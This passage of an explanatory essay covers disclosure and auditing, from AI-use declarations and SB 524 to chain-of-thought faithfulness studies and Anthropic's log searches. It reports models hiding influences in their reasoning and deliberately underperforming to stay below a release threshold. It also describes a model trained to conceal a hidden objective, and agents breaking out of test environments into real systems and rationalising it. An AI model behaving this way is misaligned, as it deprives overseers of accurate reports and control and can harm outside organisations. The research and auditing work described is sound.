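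In an article for the University of Arizona, the researchers add that being exposed by someone else reduces trust even more than disclosing AI use does. If, for example, exposure reduced trust three times as much as disclosure, an author who cared only about trust would do better by hiding AI use unless the chance of exposure were more than one in three. That chance is probably far lower for a careful author who submits to a journal that doesn't screen manuscripts.

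Later work suggests that the penalty depends on what people disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues (2026) in which readers gave their highest clarity ratings to research abstracts labelled as written by a human and edited by AI. Abstracts labelled as fully AI-written scored lowest for quality and trust. Disclosure also resolved readers' suspicions about who had written the text. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), a small experiment with news readers, found that detailed disclosures lowered trust but one-line disclosures did not.

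*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI systems that review papers. None of them marked authors down for disclosing AI assistance, but some did when authors disclosed that an AI agent had run the experiments, and all did when authors disclosed that AI had done all the work. Authors can therefore avoid most of the penalty by admitting only to minor, acceptable use, which is what nearly all of them declare. Honest disclosure hurts authors most when they have used AI heavily, at least where they aren't exaggerating its role for publicity.

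Stricter rules can strengthen this incentive. In August 2026, JAMA said that authors should not use AI to generate letters and opinion pieces, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). In Perlis and colleagues' data, declarations of AI use were more common for letters and opinion pieces than for research articles. Declaring that AI generated a letter now means admitting to a breach, so declarations for these articles will probably fall even if AI use doesn't.

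### Doctors' payments and conflicts of interest

Medical journals have asked authors for decades to declare payments from industry. Outsiders can check US doctors' declarations against Open Payments, a public government database. Since 2013, makers of drugs and medical devices have had to report most payments to doctors for publication there. Companies that fail to report can face fines, and doctors can dispute an entry before it becomes public.

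Cole Wayant and colleagues searched the database for 344 US oncologists who had written up trials behind new drug approvals (*Financial Conflicts of Interest Among Oncologist Authors of Reports of Clinical Drug Trials*, 2018). About a third had not fully disclosed payments from the company that sponsored the trial. The database contains some errors, but payments from a trial's sponsor are hard to dismiss as irrelevant.

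Kanu Okike and colleagues (2009) compared surgeons' declarations at a 2008 orthopaedics conference with payments published by five device makers, and asked surgeons to explain their omissions. The surgeons had declared 71% of the payments. Of those who explained an omission, 39% said the payment was unrelated to their presentation. When a disclosure rule is vague, as with "light editing" in rules on AI use, people can honestly disagree about what it covers or use the ambiguity as an excuse not to disclose.

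The surgeons did much better at disclosing than the AACR's authors, perhaps because companies were already publishing the payments. Taking money from a device maker is also an ordinary part of many surgeons' careers, and admitting to it may harm them less than admitting to AI use harms an author.

Disclosure can also make the underlying conduct worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested values to them. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate estimates and others for high ones.

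| How the adviser earned money | Adviser's average suggestion | Estimator's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate estimates | About $16 | About $14 |
| From high estimates, undisclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| From high estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

When estimators knew about the conflict of interest, they discounted the advice more heavily. But advisers had raised their suggestions by about $4, which more than offset the discount, so estimators ended up less accurate than they would have been without the disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to counter the expected discount, and perhaps felt freer to do so because the estimators had been warned.

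The advisers in that experiment couldn't avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have one, and those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it. An analyst who must declare AI use might similarly do the calculations herself, or she might check the AI's figures less carefully because her readers know where they came from. The coin experiments can't show which is more likely.

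### California's law on AI-drafted police reports

California combines a declaration of AI use with a record for checking it. Police forces use products such as Axon's Draft One to produce a first draft of a report from an officer's body camera audio, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025). The officer then edits and signs the report.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One, Axon's software for drafting police reports, didn't keep the original draft. An Axon product manager had said the company did this deliberately to avoid creating more "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. If a report says a suspect reached for his waistband and the footage shows he didn't, the officer can blame the software. Without the original draft, a defence lawyer can't find out whether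 the software invented the detail or the officer added it.

The governor approved SB 524 on 10 October 2025, and laws signed that year generally took effect on 1 January 2026, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 524*. PolicyRisk's *California SB 524* summarises the main duties:

- **Label.** The report must name each AI program and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
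- **Signature.** The person who prepared the report must sign to verify that they reviewed it and that the facts are true.
- **First draft.** The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
- **Audit trail.** The agency must record who used the AI and which video or audio went into the report.

A court would learn little from the label alone, because an officer who had AI fix one paragraph would use the same sentence as one who accepted a whole draft. A lawyer who has the first draft can see what the officer changed and compare both versions with the footage, which provides corroboration much like the outside evidence that patent courts require from inventors.

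The record has gaps. An analysis by the California Legislature defines the first draft as the initial text produced by AI alone, so the duty to keep it doesn't cover later versions. The California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025) shows that lawmakers also narrowed the audit trail before passing the bill. Because the software works from audio, an officer can influence the draft by describing events aloud for the camera. An officer who pastes notes into a chatbot on a private phone and leaves off the AI label creates no official draft.

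According to a California Senate press release, the public defenders who sponsored the law argued that police accounts too often become the "default truth". No one appears to have published an audit of compliance yet. An auditor could check compliance by comparing a vendor's list of the drafts it generated with the labels on the reports officers filed.

### What a retained log or an outside record adds

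These regimes differ in what a person has to do to get away with a false declaration.

| | Declaration alone | Declaration with a retained log | Declaration checked against a third party's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Most journals and universities | SB 524 | Open Payments |
| Who holds the evidence | The person declaring | That person or her employer | Someone outside both |
| If she forgets a contribution | The error usually stands | The log can correct her | The record can show that she left something out |
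| If she leaves it out on purpose | She only has to keep quiet | She has to alter the log or work outside it | She has to avoid whatever the third party records |

If the waiting-times report carried only the disclosure "AI used for editing", most readers would believe it. If the hospital had to keep the system's output, as California's police now must, an auditor could find the calculation for all three start years. But the hospital would still hold the evidence, and it has its own reasons to prefer the 18% figure.

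An AI provider could confirm that the analyst had a 40-message session on the day she chose 2019. An auditor would then know to ask about the session, but not whether it had affected the work. An Open Payments entry, which gives an amount and a date, has the same limit.

Open Payments works because almost every company that pays doctors has to report those payments. An equivalent for AI would be much easier to avoid, because an analyst could download a model and run it on her own laptop, and no company would have a record of what she asked.

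## Whether an AI system's stated reasons explain what it did

The AI system can give reasons too, just as the waiting-times analyst can. Suppose that, after it proposes 2019, she asks why, and it answers that 2019 was the last normal year before the pandemic. The log shows that she had asked for the year with the largest improvement. An auditor would want to know whether the pandemic influenced the proposal, or whether the system produced a respectable reason because she asked for one.

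Researchers can test a model's stated reasons in a way that is impossible with people. They can repeat a question with one thing changed, and they can sometimes examine the model's internal calculations. These tests show that stated reasons often leave out influences on the model's answers, though they can describe others fairly well.

### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so reasoning written before an answer can be part of the computation. If a model multiplying 17 by 6 writes "60 + 42", it can use those numbers to reach 102. If someone changed the 42 to 52, the answer would probably change too.

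An explanation that the model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. The model may base the explanation on little more than what people usually say in such cases.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer doesn't necessarily affect that answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answers changed. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others.

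A *faithful explanation* names the factors that produced the output, even if they don't justify it. "I chose 2019 because you wanted the largest fall" could be a faithful explanation, though an embarrassing one. An AI system, like a person, may also give a true and sensible reason that played no part in its choice.

### How the hint test works

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

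Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of several hints, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was D. Five of the hints consisted of added text, which makes 12 × 498 × 5 = 29,880 hinted answers. In 10,276 of these, or 34%, the model switched to the hinted answer. Another AI model judged whether the reasoning relied openly on the hint, and found that it did in 7,161 cases:

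faithfulness rate = 7,161 / 10,276 = 69.7%

The other 3,115 answers, about one in ten of all hinted answers, switched to the hinted option without acknowledging the hint's influence. Some of those switches may have happened by chance, because adding any sentence to a prompt can change a model's answer, and a random change would match the hint about a third of the time.

The result also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's second method counted telltale words such as "professor" and used AI judges only when it found none, which gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint alone, it gave 97%, compared with 54% for the first method. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often then argued for the answer as though the professor's opinion had made no difference. An auditor could face the same problem if the waiting-times system mentioned the analyst's request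 once in its reasoning and then defended 2019 on other grounds.

### Hint experiments from 2023 to 2026

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations gave reasons for whatever answer A was and almost never mentioned the pattern. Across 13 tasks, biases like this one reduced accuracy by as much as 36%.

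Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and found a faithfulness rate of 75%. He suggests the results may differ because his hints were more explicit, his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, or the company serving the model had updated it. A faithfulness rate therefore describes a model under a particular test, and an auditor can't apply it to other conversations. The 12 models in Young's study ranged from 40% to 90%, and larger models were not consistently better.

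The kind of hint made a large difference as well.

| What the hint told the model | Share of switched answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

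Models' stated reasons mentioned hints that involved breaking rules most often and social pressure least often. This is a problem for auditors of ordinary office work, where users who clearly hope for a particular result are much more common than stolen answer keys.

A reader who sees only the final answer learns even less. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The comparison is a little unfair, since the questions asked for a single option and gave the models no reason to discuss anything else. The providers of current Claude and GPT models release at most a summary of the reasoning, so many auditors will have only the answer, and outsiders can't run the full test on those models.

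AI agents also pick up clues from files and messages that they open themselves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, planted clues about a user's preferences, such as political views, in 5,000 prompts. Some clues stated the preference outright. Others were raw emails, Slack messages or browsing history from which the model had to infer it. The researchers gave the model the same text either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, then checked whether its reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference.

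All 15 models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, recorded this decision less often when the clue came from a tool result than from a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across the models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. If the waiting-times system had found the request for a big number in an email from the analyst's manager, its reasoning would be less likely to record the influence than if the analyst had typed the request herself.

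Gema and colleagues probably counted too many answers as following the clue. They included any answer that took the side the user preferred, and between 43% and 58% of answers did. An answer that picked one of two sides at random would do so about half the time. The researchers excluded questions on which the model took a firm side without any clue, but some of the remaining matches were probably luck. In those cases, the model made no decision to follow the clue, so its stated reasons had no such decision to record.

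### When reasoning leaves out a hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses failing to mention an influence with giving a false account. A model's answer comes from a huge number of simultaneous calculations, and a few paragraphs of reasoning can't describe them all. Reasoning that omits a hint may still describe other factors that affected the answer.

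They first repeated the standard test on three small models and found that the reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of switched answers. They then replaced the reasoning in those supposedly unfaithful cases with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, so the reasoning had influenced some of them. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. For example, a model might respond to the professor's opinion by looking harder for arguments for D. Those arguments could have helped it reach D, and a reader can check them.

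In another test, Zaman and Srivastava had the models answer the same question many times. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in data tags or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the nearly 90% result as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But a 13% chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would be enough to produce that result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89, and an auditor usually has only one transcript.

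Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning worthless, but the missing part may matter most in an audit. If the waiting-times system gave three sound arguments for 2019 but left out the analyst's request for the largest improvement, its account would be just as misleading if we called it incomplete.

Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. A model might agree that hospital A has longer waits than hospital B, then agree in a separate conversation that B has longer waits than A. Each argument may look convincing by itself. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

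### How Claude added 36 and 59

In hint tests, researchers use a model's answers to infer what influenced it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) instead describes how researchers traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59.

The researchers found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit precisely. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

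Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding. This resembles human confabulation.

The explanation is harmless here because anyone can check that 36 + 59 = 95 without knowing how Claude added the numbers. In a harder case, the researchers asked Claude for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily work out, and suggested an answer. Claude worked backwards from the suggestion to find intermediate steps that would lead to it, then presented them as a calculation. A reader would mistake the steps for independent support for the suggested answer. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps did match its internal ones.

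This kind of evidence is more direct than a hint test, but when Anthropic published the work, tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours, and the method captured only part of the model's computation. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital's auditor would not have.

### Models that report how they weigh their options

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Interpretability* that models can report some things about how they work, despite what the addition example might suggest. They used much the same method that one of them, Adam Morris, had used to study people choosing homes.

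Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary buyers, each choosing between products of a different kind, such as flats or refrigerators. Each buyer had five randomly chosen weights between −100 and +100. For flats, these covered features such as floor area and ceiling height, so a buyer might strongly prefer low ceilings. The models saw 50 example choices for each buyer but never the weights.

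The researchers estimated each trained model's weights from thousands of new choices. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each feature. The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When versions without the training were asked about the same weights, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense therefore can't explain the trained models' accuracy, though it could explain the accuracy of many human self-reports.

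Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the buyers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also made the models better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not instilled.

People choosing homes did somewhat better, although the tasks were too different for a strict comparison. A correlation of 0.54 is also modest. The reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual ones, so an auditor could easily be wrong to trust a particular report. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models examine their own workings or have learned to describe themselves correctly. Whether the reports are accurate matters more to an auditor, and a single choice can't show that for a model or a person.

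### Detecting planted concepts

Researchers can test whether a model's reports depend on its internal state by changing that state and seeing whether the reports change. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models. He recorded a model's internal activity while it processed text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity on a comparable prompt without them. The difference represents "all caps". He added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

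With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the planted concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing planted, none of the publicly available models reported anything. The successful reports came before the planted concept had affected the model's writing, so the model couldn't have inferred the concept from its own words. But Lindsey warns that this ability is "highly unreliable", and that the models may have invented the rest of what they wrote about the experience.

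Later work supports the basic finding and narrows it. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, again found moderate detection rates and no false alarms, and traced the ability mainly to the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models. The models could often detect that something unusual had happened but not identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with only 7 billion parameters learned to name planted concepts it had not seen in training.

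These experiments show that a model's report about itself can depend on what is happening inside it, but they fall far short of showing that a model can explain a decision. Detecting a foreign pattern is more like noticing a loud noise than knowing why you chose 2019, and even the best models missed the pattern four times out of five.

### Training models to confess

Another approach rewards models for admitting what they did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate program scores the confession only for honesty, and the score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated and admits it can therefore keep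 the reward for cheating and earn another for the admission.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" after its first sentence, which had 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI reports that in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, not of the answers that broke an instruction. If the model broke instructions in 20% of its answers, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations. OpenAI says that most failures to confess came from confusion, when the model hadn't recognised its mistake.

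The most encouraging result came from an experiment in which a model learned to give false word counts to fool a weak judge that was bad at counting. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate over time. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this was because telling the truth was easier. A judge that can't count 18 words can still check a specific admission that a sentence has the wrong number.

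A model's confession is better evidence of what it did than of why it did it. Barak and colleagues describe a test in which models were told that the developer would not release them if they scored above 50%. Some models deliberately gave wrong answers. After confession training, the model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay below the threshold, and its results on this test appeared to get worse. A monitor that read confessions also did worse than one that read the reasoning text in many tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer.

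Confessions also depend on what counts as a fault. The waiting-times system did what the analyst asked when it found the year with the largest improvement. Unless fairness to the report's readers was among the objectives the confession covered, the system could truthfully report that it had followed every instruction. Barak and colleagues similarly note that a model might honestly answer the questions people ask but not reveal what they didn't think to ask about.

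### The audit of a model with a hidden objective

An auditor who can only talk to a model is limited to what it writes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much this limit matters.

Marks and colleagues first trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that developers often use to score a model's answers during training. They trained Claude on invented documents describing such flaws, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. Claude then also exploited flaws it had encountered only in the documents. For example, it added verses about the poem itself to the end of poems. The researchers also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

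Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its objective was.

| Access | Teams | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, the model's weights and its training data | 3 | 3 |
| Conversation only | 1 | 0 |

The successful teams searched the training data, looked for patterns in the model's internal activity, and tried prompts designed to get around its training. A team that could only talk to the model could notice chocolate in a soup recipe, but would have had to guess how it was connected to the odd verses. Someone who found the invented documents could see the connection immediately.

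Evidence from inside the model also supported the finding. Anthropic's researchers identified features associated with the reward model's flaws, one of which was active in all 100 test conversations, whatever their subject. When the researchers suppressed these features together, the chance that the model would start an extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. The features therefore helped cause the behaviour, although the model tended not to disclose its goal when asked about it directly.

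One team's failure doesn't prove that conversation can never expose a hidden objective. The three successful teams all had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell which mattered more. Most models also haven't been trained to conceal a goal like this one. Even so, an outside auditor usually has the same access as the team that failed. The company that trained the model has better evidence, much as the waiting-times analyst does about her own work.

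### Stated reasons as commitments

One response is that an auditor doesn't need to know what caused an output. When a minister defends a policy in parliament, the opposition attacks the stated reasons and rarely tries to establish what the minister was thinking. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI. It draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement. On this view, an AI system's rationale is an account that people can question, even if the system made it up afterwards.

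To test what such accounts could reveal, Nguyen and colleagues trained three fairly small models on everyday rules about fairness, or on reversed versions of those rules, and gave them dilemmas about secrets and favouritism. Before this training, and without special instructions, one of the models, LLaMA, mostly gave reasons based on safety or moral principle. After it was trained on the reversed rules, 85% of its reasons were self-interested, such as protecting a reputation. An auditor who read a batch of these reasons could tell that something had changed, and might trace the change to the training data.

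The same study shows that a model's stated reasons can easily be changed by instructions. When the researchers instructed the retrained model to value honesty and fairness, all its reasons became moral. When they gave the original model the opposite instruction, 85% of its reasons became self-interested. Each result is based on only about 20 responses, but the shifts are too large to be chance. A company could therefore make its system's reasons sound more principled by editing instructions that users never see.

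A rationale that is open to challenge can also be hard to challenge. The models trained on reversed rules gave especially explicit and consistent justifications for bad choices. Nguyen and colleagues point out that readers can tell from a muddled excuse that something is wrong, but a coherent one may persuade them to accept a harmful decision.

A stated reason is still useful as a justification, which an auditor can test like any other argument. If the waiting-times system justifies choosing 2019 by calling it the last normal year, the auditor can check the hospital's records to see whether 2019 was normal, whatever caused the proposal. But the reason isn't evidence of how the system arrived at 2019, and it won't reveal the analyst's request if the system leaves that out.

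Giving a reason also probably doesn't commit the system to anything. An analyst who says she chose a baseline because it was the last normal year will look bad if she uses a different rule next year, and her manager can hold her to the original one. A chatbot may give a different reason in its next conversation and loses nothing by doing so. Its reason becomes a commitment only when a person or organisation adopts it, as when the hospital prints "last normal year" in its report and then has to defend it.

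### Testing a stated reason by running the model again

An auditor can apply the logic of the hint test instead of asking the system to explain itself. She needs the transcript, the system instructions and access to the same model version.

In the analyst's figures, the average wait was 64 days in 2018 and 71 days in 2019, so measuring from 2019 shows the larger fall. The auditor could swap the two numbers and run the conversation again, perhaps 20 times. The pandemic still came after 2019, so a system choosing the last normal year should still propose 2019. A system choosing the year that shows the largest improvement should switch to 2018. If it switches in 19 of the 20 runs, the pandemic was not the reason for its choice.

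She could also replace the analyst's question about the largest improvement with a neutral request for a suitable start year. If the system then proposes 2019 in nearly every run, the year has some support that doesn't depend on the analyst's wishes.

These tests work only for influences that the auditor thinks of and that appear in the log. Removing the question wouldn't help if a note in the system's memory still pointed to the same answer. The tests also explain only the system's proposal, not the analyst's decision about whether to accept it, because nobody can rerun that decision with different figures.

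## Auditing AI agents from their logs

If the hospital gives the whole waiting-times report to an AI agent, the agent picks the start year, does the calculations and writes the text, so the auditor no longer has to reconstruct an analyst's decision. The surrounding software can record every step. The agent can't ring a colleague on a private phone or think the problem over at the weekend, as an analyst could.

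Agents' logs can therefore be much more complete than records of people's work. But they can be far too long to read, and several agents may share a task. An agent's motives are also at least as hard to establish as an analyst's. Anthropic faced these problems in 2026, when it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts to find out what its models had done.

### What carries over from audits of people

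Time-stamped entries are as useful for auditing an agent as for auditing a laboratory technician. If the software records that an agent opened a file at 14:02, the agent didn't write that entry, and it can't edit the entry if the log is on a machine it can't reach. A log the agent can reach is no more reliable than an unwitnessed notebook.

Outside systems can also corroborate an agent's log. When an agent submits a form, the website receives a copy. When it sends data over a network, the network's monitoring software may record the traffic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a serious incident this way. Its *Incident Report* describes how the security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026. Staff then used the agents' transcripts to find out what had happened, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

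The same incident shows how work can spread across several logs. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. An auditor who read only a later agent's log would see that agent using an account but not how the account was created.

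Even automatic logging can fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both a safeguard and the record of what it would have flagged. This affected about 133 million exchanges by some 50,000 people, mostly contractors for outside vendors, until April 2026. The raw transcripts survived, but anyone looking for the worrying ones had to search all of them.

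### How Anthropic's first search missed an incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises that involved retrieving a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and gave them access.

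Some of the incidents dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so the transcripts may have been the only reason anyone found out.

The AI agent's search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company had relied on the agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while collecting records for METR, which was going to review the incidents independently. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

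Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and no others as severe.

The first search failed because its list of transcripts was incomplete. An outsider given those 141,006 transcripts could have read them all without learning that others existed. Anthropic found the gap only when it had to assemble records for someone else. This is a good argument for outside audits, because preparing for one can reveal missing records before the auditor reads anything.

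The wider scan found the four known incidents again, which was a useful check on it. But all four involved internet access, which the first stage looked for, so this is only weak evidence of how well the scan would detect other kinds of misconduct. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, and a reviewer may overlook mistakes it tends to make itself.

### What it would take to read 9.2 million transcripts

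Suppose people had reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts instead of Claude, spending two minutes on each:

9,200,000 × 2 minutes = 18,400,000 minutes, or about 307,000 hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 150 person-years. Reading all 481 million would take about 8,000.

Two minutes is also much too short for the transcripts that matter most. The seven runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, and the one that worried Anthropic most contained 1,881 actions. Reading it in two minutes would mean taking in nearly 16 actions a second.

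Reading a random sample can expose an analyst's habits, but it is almost useless for finding rare incidents. The three incidents found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs. An auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

Software therefore has to do most of the reading, and people can only check what it flags.

### How many false alarms a reviewer can afford

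An automated reviewer has to avoid flagging innocent transcripts as well as catch the bad ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of bad transcripts it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of innocent ones it leaves alone. The number of false alarms is

(1 − specificity) × number of innocent transcripts

Anthropic's second stage had 9.2 million transcripts to review, seven of them from the known incidents. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured a sensitivity of 96.5% and a specificity of 80.8% for an AI auditor with a different job, checking discussions among medical AI agents. As an illustration, a reviewer with that accuracy would probably catch at least six of the seven transcripts. It would also wrongly flag almost 1.8 million others, so only about one flag in 260,000 would be correct.

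| Specificity | False alarms | Time to check them at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 80.8% | 1,766,400 | 29 person-years |
| 99% | 92,000 | 1.5 person-years |
| 99.9% | 9,200 | 8 weeks for one person |
| 99.99% | 920 | 4 days for one person |

Even in the last row, fewer than 1% of the flags would be genuine. A person who has dismissed several hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next flag too.

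The medical auditor's 80.8% specificity is also a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 400 cases, 200 of which it had flagged, and medical experts disagreed with 48 of those flags. Its specificity would probably be much higher in a collection where it flagged a much smaller share of cases. Anyone planning a large search should test the reviewer on transcripts like those it will search, nearly all of which come from innocent runs.

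### Why Anthropic changed its account of the motive

The transcripts showed what the Claude models had done, but Anthropic changed its mind about why they had done it. In July it wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Its main evidence was the models' reasoning text, which regularly referred to the internet as a simulation.

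In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying its July account had relied too heavily on the model's own statements about its beliefs. By then the investigators had used four methods on the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5.

The investigators first compared the model's reasoning text with the evidence it had. During the incident, the model clearly described about 1% of the results as signs of the real internet, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and didn't address whether the rest were real or simulated. But when the investigators showed other copies of Mythos 5 each result by itself, those copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. An inability to recognise the evidence therefore doesn't explain why the model treated so little of it as real.

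The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its harmful plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. Later in the run, the figure fell almost to zero. Elsewhere, when the investigators described a question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27%. When they asked the model why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. These answers contradict one another, so some must be wrong.

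**Rerunning edited transcripts** tests a motive without relying on the model's self-reports. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the investigators added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. A sincere belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain why it went ahead.

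The model's beliefs did play some part, though. When the investigators inserted a statement that the system was live and on the public internet, the model never carried out the original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model immediately in 90% of reruns if it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity made it more likely to continue.

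The investigators also examined the model's internal activity. One tool turned patterns of this activity into plain-language paragraphs, and another measured how closely a pattern was associated with particular words. Together, the results were weak evidence that the model sometimes expressed more confidence than its internal state supported. But the first tool's paragraphs can contain made-up content, and the second tool scores only single words.

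Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in ways that justified what it was already doing, and had been reckless about possible harm. It found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. The company trusts reasoning text and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. For this purpose the reruns seem more convincing, since the other two depend on the model's honesty and self-knowledge, which are in doubt. But when a rerun lasted several steps, another Claude model had to make up the outside systems' responses. And if the transcript already contained harmful actions, the model may partly have been continuing that pattern.

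### When a model's good behaviour was luck

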